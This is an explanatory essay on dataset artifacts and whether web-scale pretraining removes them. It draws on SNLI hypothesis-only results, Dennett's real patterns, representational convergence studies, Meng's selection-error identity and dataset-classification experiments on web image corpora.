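# Does Web-Scale Pretraining Data Remove Dataset Artifacts?

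## Patterns in a dataset and patterns in the world

A dataset artifact is a regularity that comes from how people collected, labelled or processed the data and that does not hold outside the dataset. Machine learning models readily learn artifacts because training adjusts them towards whatever helps predict the training examples, and an artifact can help as much as a fact about the world. For a long time, researchers trained models on datasets built for one purpose, mostly with a few thousand to a few million examples. The largest models now learn from web-scale corpora, which software gathers automatically from the web and which contain hundreds of millions to trillions of items. It is not obvious whether artifacts disappear at that scale, and the answer affects how well a model's test scores predict its performance on material that nobody collected for a test.

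### The SNLI result

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) illustrates the problem on a small scale. It holds about 550,000 pairs of sentences. The premise is a photo caption from Flickr. The hypothesis either follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral), and a model has to pick the right label. The hypotheses came from paid crowd workers, who were shown captions and asked to write three new sentences about each: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false.

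In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on the premise, since a sentence about pets on a couch contradicts some captions and not others. The classifier still got 67.0 percent of the labels right, compared with 34.3 percent for always guessing the most common label.

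The workers fell into habits when writing sentences. Captions usually describe people doing something, so workers could quickly write a false sentence by starting it with "Nobody" or saying the people were asleep. For sentences that might be true, they added a purpose or an adjective. For true ones, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of these habits. The sample premise, about two dogs running through a field, came with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were both among the strongest signs of entailment.

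Systems that did receive the premise relied on the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into items the hypothesis-only classifier got right and items it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4 percent on the first group and 72.7 percent on the second. Part of that gap may exist only because some items are harder for any system. The system had learned something about inference, since 72.7 percent is about twice the chance rate, but its overall score of 86.5 percent overstated how much. Tests of current language models also contain cues that give away answers. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) picked out the correct answers in a two-choice truthfulness test 68.9 percent of the time without using the questions.

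### When a pattern is real

The "nobody" cue is a real pattern. *Real Patterns*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), proposes a test that makes this claim precise. The essay is about whether beliefs exist, but it starts with six small pictures, each made of 900 black and white dots. A program drew every picture by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black bars, and then added random noise, more to some pictures than to others.

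Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A picture with little noise can be sent in a shorter message, such as "print the bars, then flip the following few dots." As the noise rises, the list of exceptions lengthens, until for the noisiest picture this message is no shorter than the full listing. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than listing the data item by item, whether or not anyone has found that description. The description's length must include its own rules. Labelling the six pictures A to F and sending one letter does not count, because a system with a name for every possible picture would need names as long as the listings.

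The "nobody" cue passes this test because it saves more bits than it takes to state. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) reports word counts for a sample of 133,629 SNLI training pairs. "Nobody" occurs 592 times, 93 percent of them in contradictions. In information theory, an outcome with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to send. If the three labels are equally likely, each takes log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits, and 592 labels take about 940. If the receiver knows the rule "nobody means contradiction, 93 percent of the time", the same labels take about 260 bits, at 0.10 bits for each label that fits the rule and roughly 4.8 for each exception. The rule therefore saves about 680 bits, and stating it (one word, one label, one percentage) takes a few dozen.

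That reduction is small, about 0.3 percent of the bits needed to encode all the labels in the sample. The classifier reaches 67 percent accuracy by combining many weak cues like this one. A classifier that Proebsting and Poliak trained on SNLI barely beat always guessing the most common label when it was limited to its ten most informative words.

Compression and prediction are closely related because a label takes fewer bits to send when it can be predicted well. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues more generally that the features that make a model predictive also let it compress the data. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) requires a real pattern both to shorten the description and to support better-than-chance predictions of existing or future data. Dennett imagines people betting on the next dot and getting rich if their pattern is real,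 and he describes each picture as "a window on an indefinitely larger world of further data".

Whether a pattern continues outside the observed window depends on how the new data are produced. The next dot comes from the same printer as the last one, so the pattern continues. Similarly, a rule that treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction will predict new SNLI labels well, provided that the new pairs come from the same sort of worker following the same instructions. The rule fails for English at large because whether a sentence containing "nobody" contradicts an earlier sentence depends on the earlier sentence. Stating the rule therefore uses bits without saving any.

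### Dataset-real and world-real

A pattern is *dataset-real* if it helps compress or predict a given dataset, whether or not it holds in the world. It is *world-real* if it also helps predict cases gathered in other ways. An artifact is dataset-real but not world-real.

How a dataset is built seems to affect whether its hypotheses alone give away the labels. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a separate hypothesis-only classifier on each of ten inference datasets. On SNLI, the classifier reached 69.0 percent accuracy. Another of the ten, MPE, also draws on captions of Flickr photographs, but its makers built the hypotheses by simplifying existing captions and didn't ask anyone to write false ones. On MPE, the classifier scored 42.4 percent, the same as always guessing the most common label. MPE has only 10,000 pairs,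 so the classifier could have missed a weak cue, but nothing like SNLI's appeared. The evidence from SICK, whose makers generated sentences by rule, is mixed. The classifier did no better there than guessing the most common label, but Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation did help predict SICK's labels.

Proebsting and Poliak gave the language model GPT-4 the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received and had it write new hypotheses. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses scored 72 percent on SNLI's own test items and 88 percent on GPT-4's, so the cues it had learned carried over to new sentences and worked better there. Success on new data is therefore weak evidence that a pattern holds in the world if the new data came from the same procedure as the training data.

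A pattern can also hold throughout a language but be almost no help in predicting a dataset's labels. In English, "not" reverses many inferences. If something is a dog, it is an animal, and if it is not an animal, it is not a dog. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) reports that only 38 SNLI examples have a negation in both premise and hypothesis, and that models trained on SNLI did not learn the reversal.

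Simply deleting the offending examples does not work either, because each one is correctly labelled and the fault lies in the proportions of the sample. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction with the word "no" would create a new artifact, since "no" would then appear mostly in neutral and entailed sentences. Dennett describes a similar effect in images, where a filter that repeatedly gives each dot the majority colour of its neighbourhood turns blurry bands into bars with sharp edges that the original process did not produce.

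Most datasets mix both kinds of pattern, and the artifacts do not always hurt performance much. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, apply Dennett's criterion to a network that detects breast cancer metastases in images of lymph node tissue. They trained it on slides from one Dutch hospital and tested it on slides from another, which prepares and stains its tissue differently. They divide the real patterns in each hospital's images into a part specific to that hospital and a part common to both, which they take to be the look of metastasis. The network ranked a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one with probability 0.98 on unseen slides from the first hospital and 0.94 on slides from the second, where 0.5 is chance.

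So most of what the network had learned transferred. The training recipe may partly explain this, because it randomly altered the brightness and colour of the images and so made exact stain colours a poor guide. The evidence also comes from only two hospitals, both Dutch. Pizzochero and Ratti decline to say whether the common part is the structure of the disease or only what stays constant across the datasets studied. In practice, calling a pattern "world-real" always means that it has held across the collection methods tested so far.

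### Training on the web

When a model relies on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about, researchers call the feature a *shortcut* or a spurious feature. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of shortcuts, mentions pneumonia detectors that relied on metal tokens visible in chest X-rays from different hospitals. Ordinary training minimises the average error over the training set, so it does not favour signs of disease over a token that predicts the answer equally well. Relying on a shortcut becomes a problem under *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on.

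The standard dataset for image recognition in the 2010s was ImageNet, whose most used version has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Its makers searched the web for pictures of each category and paid crowd workers to confirm what the pictures showed. Models learned to output one of the 1,000 labels.

In *pretraining* on web data, by contrast, a developer first trains a general model on a huge corpus with no particular use in mind, and adapts it later or not at all. Language models are usually pretrained to predict the next word of a text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be a piece of a word), and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Up to a choice of units, this is the number of bits from the "nobody" calculation. Pretraining a language model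 is therefore close to a literal search for Dennett's real patterns, specifically those in the corpus.

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it on 400 million images from the web and the texts that accompanied them. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a text, and training makes the two lists more similar for matching pairs and less similar for mismatched ones. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption whose list is closest to the picture's. This is called *zero-shot* use because the model received no labelled training examples for the task. Whatever the cause, CLIP also lost much less accuracy than ImageNet models when the style of the test pictures changed.

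A few corpora recur in the research. Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of billions of web pages, is a main source of text for language models. YFCC contains about 100 million photos and videos that Flickr users uploaded, often with titles and tags. The non-profit LAION extracted images and their accompanying text from Common Crawl and kept only the pairs whose image and text were similar enough according to a CLIP model. Its largest release has nearly six billion pairs. DataComp supplies a pool of 12.8 billion pairs, also from Common Crawl, which researchers use to compare filtering methods.

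### The convergence claim

The optimistic view, the *convergence claim*, is that dataset-real and world-real patterns come to coincide as corpora grow into broad samples of the world. The "nobody" cue worked because all of SNLI came from one procedure. On this view, a habit of one group of annotators barely helps a model predict a corpus of news reports, recipes, court records and holiday photos from millions of people. A model that uses its limited capacity to learn that habit therefore does worse than one that learns how negation works.

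The weaker claim is that more data from more sources removes the quirks of individual datasets. If models kept relying on a cue from one source while the corpus around it grew a hundredfold, that would be evidence against the claim. A classifier that could tell which web corpus an unfamiliar image came from would also be evidence against it, provided the classifier relied on traces of how the images were collected rather than on differences in subject matter.

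The strong form adds that the remaining patterns reflect the structure of the world. A regularity that holds in web data at any scale, but fails in data collected another way, such as through a survey or commissioned photographs, would be evidence against it. A second web corpus cannot expose such a regularity, for the same reason that GPT-4's sentences could not expose those in SNLI. A model's mistakes alone do not refute either form, since the model may be too small, or trained too briefly, to learn a pattern that its corpus contains.

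The strong form implies the weak one, but the weak form could be true without the strong one, because every source might reflect the same habit. MultiNLI, the successor to SNLI, offers a small precedent. It took its premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres, and the accuracy of Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier fell from 67 percent on SNLI to between 52 and 54 percent on MultiNLI. MultiNLI is the smaller dataset, so the drop presumably came from variety rather than volume. The classifier still beat always guessing the most common label by at least 17 points, because crowd workers were still writing sentences to order.

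## What a larger corpus corrects and what it leaves in place

### The argument for convergence

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give the most developed argument for the strong form of the convergence claim. Networks convert images or text into lists of numbers called *representations*. Two networks have similar representations if they place the same items close together, even when the numbers differ. Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data, including those trained only on images and those trained only on text, are converging on a single representation, which they take to be a statistical model of the reality behind the data.

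Huh and colleagues argue that every training example and every task rules out some representations, so fewer of them suit a thousand tasks than suit ten. A network that only has to predict SNLI's labels can get many of them right from cues like the word "nobody". If it also has to translate and summarise the same sentences, those cues are of little use, and it does better with a representation of what the sentences mean. Huh and colleagues add that larger networks are more likely to reach the best solution because they can express more solutions, and that training favours simple ones.

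Elimination alone shows only that networks will agree on whatever fits the corpus. Huh and colleagues connect the corpus to the world by arguing that models which reduce their average error on a growing dataset also reduce it on reality. This is true if the dataset is a random sample of reality. They don't claim that the web is such a sample, and their prediction that scale will remove false statements and bias is conditional on training data that are sufficiently lossless and diverse.

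Their mathematical version shows why the condition matters. It assumes a world of separate events in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. A common training method rewards a network for telling observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. Up to a constant, the ideal network of this kind rates the similarity of two observations *a* and *b* by their pointwise mutual information:

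PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ]

This is positive when *a* and *b* occur together more often than by chance, and negative when they occur together less often. Each picture or sentence stands for one event, so pictures occur together exactly as often as the events they stand for, and so do sentences. A network trained on pictures therefore learns the same similarities as one trained on sentences.

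An event appears on the web only if somebody decides to record it and upload the result. If people photograph birthday parties more readily than commutes, the probabilities in the formula are those of photographs, and a perfect learner will recover them. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover observations that lose information. They also expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, without exaggerating them, but say the biases will not necessarily disappear. In effect, they predict that models will learn dataset-real patterns faithfully, whether or not those patterns are world-real.

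### Do the representations converge?

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that the vision model placed closest to it, did the same for its caption with the language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. This means 1.6 of the ten neighbours were shared, compared with 0.1 of the ten by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong agreement. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled each other more.

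Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Larger networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which produces more chance correlation. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so a high match by chance is more likely. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which caption went with which image, recomputing the score each time, and counting only what exceeded the shuffled scores.

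The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 when agreement was measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities in a dataset at once. When agreement was measured by counting shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall layout. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues found instead that models agreed on which items belong together, both locally and across the whole dataset, but agreed much less on distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues found that the measure of grouping across the whole dataset mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour count. They also traced the drop in CKA partly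 to correcting a maximum over layers, and they regard convergence of the overall layout as an open question.

The neighbour count has its own weakness, because it uses only 1,024 images. The closest match to a photograph of a car may be some other vehicle, which both models pick because the pool contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the pool to 15 million images, and the score of one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger pool, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption that names the same make of car. The ten nearest neighbours also get closer to the original item as the pool grows, which Shi and colleagues think explains at least part of the fall. But pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged pools. When Koepke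 and colleagues compared the nearest 1 percent of the pool instead of the nearest ten items, agreement between vision and language models held steady at every pool size. So vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the upward trend when ability is measured by reasoning and knowledge tests. Poor captions may be partly responsible. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 language models and found a correlation of 0.46 between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model on the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. The correlation was 0.66 on detailed captions written by people, and still 0.59 after the researchers cut those captions to a tenth of their length. With better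 captions, agreement between the language and vision models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind.

Some convergence therefore seems real, though coarser than the original hypothesis suggests. But it is weak evidence about the world, because models can also agree simply by learning from the same data. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small models on datasets that shared from none to all of their examples. With few exceptions, the more examples two models shared, the more similar they became, even on test material unlike anything in their training. The researchers also trained pairs of models on identical images with different labels (shape, digit or colour) and found more similarity when the tasks overlapped, which supports the elimination argument. Their models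 were far smaller than commercial ones, but many commercial language models also share training sources, such as Common Crawl and Wikipedia.

Architecture may also contribute. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA score of 0.864 between language models with random weights and only 0.612 between trained ones. That comparison is hard to interpret because network size easily inflates CKA.

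*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates the difficulty to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a signal accompanies two different things, correlation alone cannot determine which one it represents. Two networks trained on chest X-rays from the same hospitals could agree closely because both had learned to detect the hospitals' metal tokens. To know whether their shared representation is world-real, one has to know how the X-rays were sampled from patients and how the sample's errors change as it grows.

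### Noise shrinks, selection need not

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of error in a sample. One is *sampling noise*, which comes from the chance of which items are drawn. For a random sample of *n* items from a large population, the average typically misses the true value by σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of the quantity, so a hundred times more data cuts the noise to a tenth. For example, SNLI has 38 cases with a negation in both sentences. A percentage estimated from 38 random cases has a standard error of up to 8 points, compared with up to 0.8 points for 3,800 cases. A larger random sample therefore helps, particularly with rare words, objects and constructions that a small dataset barely contains.

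*Selection error* arises when what enters the sample depends on the quantity being measured. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for its size. Take a population of *N* items, and let *G* be the quantity of interest, for example 1 for people who support a candidate and 0 for everyone else. Let *R* be 1 for items in the dataset and 0 for the rest, and let *f* be the fraction of the population that the dataset contains. Writing E for an average over the whole population, the dataset's average is E(*RG*)/E(*R*). Its error is the difference between that and the true average E(*G*):

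error = E(*RG*)/E(*R*) − E(*G*) = [E(*RG*) − E(*R*)E(*G*)] / E(*R*) = Cov(*R*, *G*) / *f*

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Call the correlation between *R* and *G* ρ, and the standard deviation of *G* σ. Since *R* is always 0 or 1 and averages *f*, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1−*f*)). Putting these in gives Meng's identity:

error = ρ × √((1−*f*)/*f*) × σ

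The three factors represent data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any dataset whose recorded values are correct.

Suppose half of a population supports the candidate, so σ is 0.5, and a dataset covers half of the population, with ρ at 0.05. The middle factor is then 1, and the error is 0.05 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.025. The estimate of support from the dataset is therefore 52.5 percent instead of 50. A random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 0.5/√400, which is also 0.025, so the dataset is about as accurate as that sample. In the United States, which has roughly 230 million eligible voters, a dataset covering half of them would include 115 million people.

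In this example, a slight imbalance is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05, with the dataset including 52.5 percent of supporters and 47.5 percent of everyone else. Random sampling keeps ρ down to about 1/√*N*, which is why pollsters can ignore the size of the population. Self-selection does not limit ρ in this way. Meng used a large survey from before the 2016 US election to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for people's willingness to report that they would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, an estimate based on answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, is again only about as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400. The estimate would be biased, but its conventional margin of error would be tiny. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for the way more data can make people more confident in a wrong answer.

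Whether a larger dataset helps depends on what stays constant as it grows. If ρ remains at 0.05, the error in the example falls to 0.008 at 90 percent coverage and to 0.0025 at 99 percent. According to *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post on the paradox, people rightly expect a 99 percent sample to be accurate but wrongly extend that intuition to samples that are merely big. When a corpus grows through more of the same collection, it is more natural to assume a constant ratio between the groups' chances of inclusion than a constant ρ. In that case, ρ rises with coverage and cancels the gain. If supporters are always about 1.1 times as likely as others to be in the dataset, they make up 52.5 percent of it whether it covers a thousandth of the population or half.

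The identity is about averages, and a trained model does more than average. Still, much of what a language model learns consists of frequencies in context, such as how often one word follows another, and each of these is an average with its own ρ. Nobody knows these values for a web corpus, and they can't be estimated from the corpus alone, because every item in it has *R* = 1 and estimating ρ requires information about the items left out. Meng could estimate ρ for 2016 only because the election result was known.

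During the COVID-19 pandemic, survey estimates could be checked against vaccination records. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake*, found that two very large American surveys put the share of vaccinated adults much too high in the spring of 2021, while a far smaller survey came closer. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same pattern in India when it compared two surveys with the government's vaccination records. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, was off by 37 percent on average, and the smaller one, with 2,700, by 14 percent. The two surveys recruited people differently, and the larger one's extra respondents did not make up for that.

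Combining surveys would help if their errors went in different directions, but in Germany most went in the same direction. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examines 34 surveys of vaccination among adults under 60. The confidence intervals of 29 surveys missed the benchmark rate, and 24 of those 29 overestimated it.

### Mixing sources

A web corpus combines far more sources than that, and the weak form of the convergence claim relies on their quirks being different. Imagine a task with two equally common labels and a cue, such as a word, that agrees with the right label 90 percent of the time in source A and 50 percent of the time, which is chance, everywhere else. If A's share of the corpus is *w*, the cue agrees with the label in the whole corpus at a rate of

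0.9*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

When A is the entire corpus, the rate is 90 percent. When A makes up 1 percent of it, the rate is 50.4 percent, and a model that relied on the cue would do hardly better than guessing. People hope web data will dilute the habits of any one group of annotators in this way, but this works only if the other sources are free of the cue. If every source has it, the rate is 90 percent at any corpus size and in any mixture.

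A processing step applied to the whole corpus can introduce errors that adding more websites does not dilute. LAION, for example, filtered its image-text pairs with CLIP, so any systematic errors in CLIP's scores affected pairs from every website.

Dilution also differs from removal. To check whether an observed rate of agreement p̂ could be chance, one can compute how many standard errors separate it from the rate *p*₀ that one would expect without a cue:

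*z* = (p̂ − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

For the diluted cue, the numerator is 0.004. If 10,000 items contain the cue, the standard error is 0.005 and *z* is 0.8, which is indistinguishable from chance. With a million items, the cue is no stronger, but the standard error falls to 0.0005 and *z* rises to 8, which is too large to attribute to chance.

The same holds for description length, which determines whether a pattern is real in Dennett's sense. Knowing that a cue is right 50.4 percent of the time saves about 0.00005 bits per label. Over 10,000 items, this saves half a bit, far less than it takes to state the rule. Over a million items it saves about 46 bits, roughly enough to state the rule, and over a billion it saves 46,000. Enlarging a corpus can therefore turn faint regularities into dataset-real patterns. But the saving per item remains tiny, so a model with limited capacity gains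 more by learning other patterns first, and a model that did learn the diluted rule would rarely make errors because of it.

The danger is greater if the model can recognise which items come from source A, just as image classifiers can often tell which dataset an image came from. The model can then apply the cue only where it works. Within A, the cue still agrees with the label 90 percent of the time and saves 0.53 bits per label. In a corpus of a million items that contain the cue, 10,000 of them from A, this comes to about 5,300 bits instead of 46. Mixing has then weakened the cue on average but not within A, so it can still mislead the model on new items that look like A.

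### A test for artifacts, and what it cannot tell

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed the formula for *z* in *Competency Problems* as a test for artifacts in language data. They assume that understanding a sentence means combining its words, so no single word should reveal the answer. A task is a *competency problem* if, given any one simple feature, all labels remain equally likely. A word counts as an artifact if the labels that occur with it are more uneven than chance would explain.

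They model the bias of dataset builders as a habit of rejection. Someone drafts examples for a two-label task in which a certain word appears equally often with both labels. Whenever the word turns up with the label that feels wrong for it, the writer discards the draft with probability *r* and starts again. For every example with the favoured label, 1 − *r* examples with the other label survive, so the favoured label's share is

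1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

Without rejection this rate is 50 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as *r* approaches 1. A rate of 90 percent requires discarding 89 percent of the unwelcome drafts, while a rate of 50.4 percent requires discarding only 1.6 percent. The formula does not depend on the number of examples, so more data from the same procedure makes the measured rate more precise but does not change its expected value. The same was true in the survey example, where the ratio of inclusion was constant.

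Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI. They set *p*₀ to one third because there are three labels, and used a strict threshold because they were testing 28,000 words. A very large number of words failed, including not only words like "nobody" but also common words that lean only slightly towards one label, such as "for" and "to" in neutral sentences and "there" and "near" in entailed ones.

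Models pick up such leanings. When Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time, words with high *z* scores raised its confidence in the associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with low scores. On RTE, another inference dataset, the difference for entailment was only 2 points. One-word inputs are artificial, so these figures show the direction of a word's effect but not how much it matters in a full sentence.

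Gardner and colleagues' more contentious premise is that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Film reviews that contain "amazing", for example, are usually favourable. They count this correlation as an artifact because a competent reader would not rely on the word alone, though they grant that it is useful to anyone who only wants to sort reviews. It probably also holds outside the dataset. They also concede that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary, and that their test flags some plain facts of grammar, such as that "of" almost never attaches to the verb "have" in a phrase like "have a lot of".

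Jacob Eisenstein (2022) took the objection further in *Informativeness and Invariance*. Using a toy grammar, he showed that changing a word can leave a label the same even though the two are correlated, and can change the label even though they are not. He argued that deciding which correlations threaten a model's reliability requires knowledge of the domain.

The test therefore detects patterns that exist in the dataset but doesn't distinguish artifacts from other patterns. This matters less with a few thousand examples, because the test then detects only strong regularities. With billions of examples, almost any word will correlate detectably with almost any label, either because of how people use language or because of how someone assembled the corpus.

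## Whether web datasets can still be told apart

A model that recognises which dataset an example came from can use a cue only on examples from datasets where that cue works. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) introduced a test called Name That Dataset, in which a classifier receives one image and has to pick the dataset it came from. If the datasets were unbiased samples of the same visual world, every image would be equally likely to come from any of them, and no classifier could beat guessing on new images.

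To put this precisely, take *K* datasets of equal size and let *p*ᵢ(*x*) be the probability of drawing image *x* from dataset *i*. The best any classifier can do is to pick the dataset in which the image is most probable, which gives

accuracy = (1/*K*) Σₓ maxᵢ *p*ᵢ(*x*)

If all the *p*ᵢ are the same, the sum is 1 and the accuracy is at chance, 1/*K*. Higher accuracy on new images means the datasets differ, so they cannot all be unbiased samples. Chance accuracy does not show that they are unbiased, because datasets that share a bias are also hard to tell apart. Torralba and Efros would have preferred to compare each dataset with the world, but that would require a dataset of the world, which could be biased too.

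Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets then in use. It named the right dataset 39 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent by chance, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as the training set grew. Different subject matter explained much of this, since some datasets had more street scenes and others more single objects. But when they cropped the images to show only cars, a classifier choosing among five datasets was still right 61 percent of the time. One dataset had more side views, and another had many racing cars.

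Differences in what datasets include are called *selection bias*, and differences in how people photograph those things are called *capture bias*. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) describes capture bias as covering both the device and the collector's preferences for viewpoint and lighting. A device can leave traces in the pixels that no person would notice, and these traces are central to the dispute over web data.

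### Three web corpora

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test on YFCC, DataComp and Conceptual 12M, a set of 12 million image-text pairs from the web. They trained a network on a million images from each and tested it on 10,000 new ones from each. It correctly identified the source of 84.7 percent, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. A network with 7,000 parameters, instead of the usual 27 million, reached 72.4 percent. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4 percent.

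As a control, Liu and He divided YFCC at random into three parts. A network could memorise which part each training image came from if the training set was small enough, but it scored about 33 percent on new images, which is chance. The result for the real corpora therefore reflects patterns that carry over to unseen images.

Liu and He also tried all 20 combinations of three datasets from six. Accuracy exceeded 80 percent in 16 of them, and the other four all included both DataComp and LAION. Both were drawn from Common Crawl and filtered with CLIP, so the fact that they are hard to tell apart is not evidence that either is representative.

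The network might have relied on traces of image compression or colour processing. To check, Liu and He trained and tested it on images they had blurred, recoloured, shrunk or added noise to. Accuracy fell but stayed high, and was still 68.4 percent on images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network used more than these low-level traces.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, looked for the information that distinguishes the corpora. They converted the images into versions that each kept only some of the original information, and trained a new classifier on each version. Their training was shorter than Liu and He's, so accuracy on the original images was slightly lower.

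| What the classifier received | Accuracy (chance: 33.3 percent) |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0 |
| Images rebuilt from a compressed code | 77.4 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1 |
| Maps giving the type of object at each pixel | 69.8 |
| One-sentence captions written by a model | 63.8 |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| Average colour | 48.5 |

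The caption classifier provides the best evidence that the corpora differ in content, because it received only words. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, DataComp has single objects and graphics on plain backgrounds, and CC falls between the two. Zeng and colleagues attribute these differences to how the corpora were built. YFCC's images come from Flickr, where users upload landscapes and pictures of social occasions, while DataComp's makers kept images that resembled ImageNet's and had high CLIP scores for matching their captions.

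These are differences in proportion, and modest ones can be enough to tell the datasets apart. If outdoor scenes made up 70 percent of one corpus and 30 percent of another, a classifier that checked only for outdoor scenes would be right 70 percent of the time.

### The resolution objection

A network with 7,000 parameters beats researchers by 27 points, which would be odd if the task were about content. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that much of the signal comes from the images' original resolution. Liu and He resized all images to a common size and reasoned that this kept the network from directly using the original dimensions. But resizing leaves traces, because a small image that has been enlarged is smoother than a large one that has been shrunk. These traces can help identify an image's source because the corpora differ in their typical sizes.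 Among images about 100 pixels across, most come from DataComp, while CC is the most common source at about 640 pixels.

Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks to tell the corpora apart, then tested them on computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. The networks assigned 75 to 83 percent of the 100-pixel textures to DataComp and 49 to 57 percent of the 640-pixel textures to CC. Resolution can therefore determine the answer when an image has no content. The test does not show how much resolution matters in photographs, where content can also affect the answer.

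In a second experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank real images to 112 pixels and enlarged them to 224, which made the traces of their original size more alike. Accuracy fell from 84–87 percent to 68–72 percent. Some of that drop may come from lost fine detail. The networks also had only 10,000 training images per corpus, whereas Liu and He's network, with a million per corpus, still reached 78.4 percent on images of 64 by 64 pixels.

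Saleknia and Sabokrou then resized each image to 224 pixels and back to its original size, and subtracted the original from the result. Networks trained only on these difference images reached 88 to 89 percent accuracy, higher than networks trained on the images themselves. Resizing barely changes an original smaller than 224 pixels, so its difference image is nearly blank. The difference images therefore reveal a lot about image size, but those of larger originals also contain the edges of objects. Zeng and colleagues' results for outlines suggest that edges alone reveal a good deal about the source.

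To measure content separately, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a network trained without labels to represent an image similarly however it is cropped or recoloured. They clustered its representations into three groups without using the images' sources, then matched the groups to the three corpora in the way that put the most images in the right group, which was 46.95 percent. They describe this as near chance and conclude that supervised classifiers greatly overstate the differences in content.

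This conclusion is too strong, because clustering finds the largest differences in the data, and the differences between corpora may be smaller. Suppose two numbers describe each image. The first is −10 for indoor scenes and +10 for outdoor ones, and each corpus is half indoor and half outdoor. The second is −1 for every image in corpus A and +1 for every image in corpus B. An algorithm that looks for two compact groups will separate indoor from outdoor scenes, because each image is then at a squared distance of 1 from the centre of its group, whereas separating the corpora would make that distance 100. The resulting groups match the corpora for only 50 percent of images, although a classifier that uses the second number can identify the corpus of every image.

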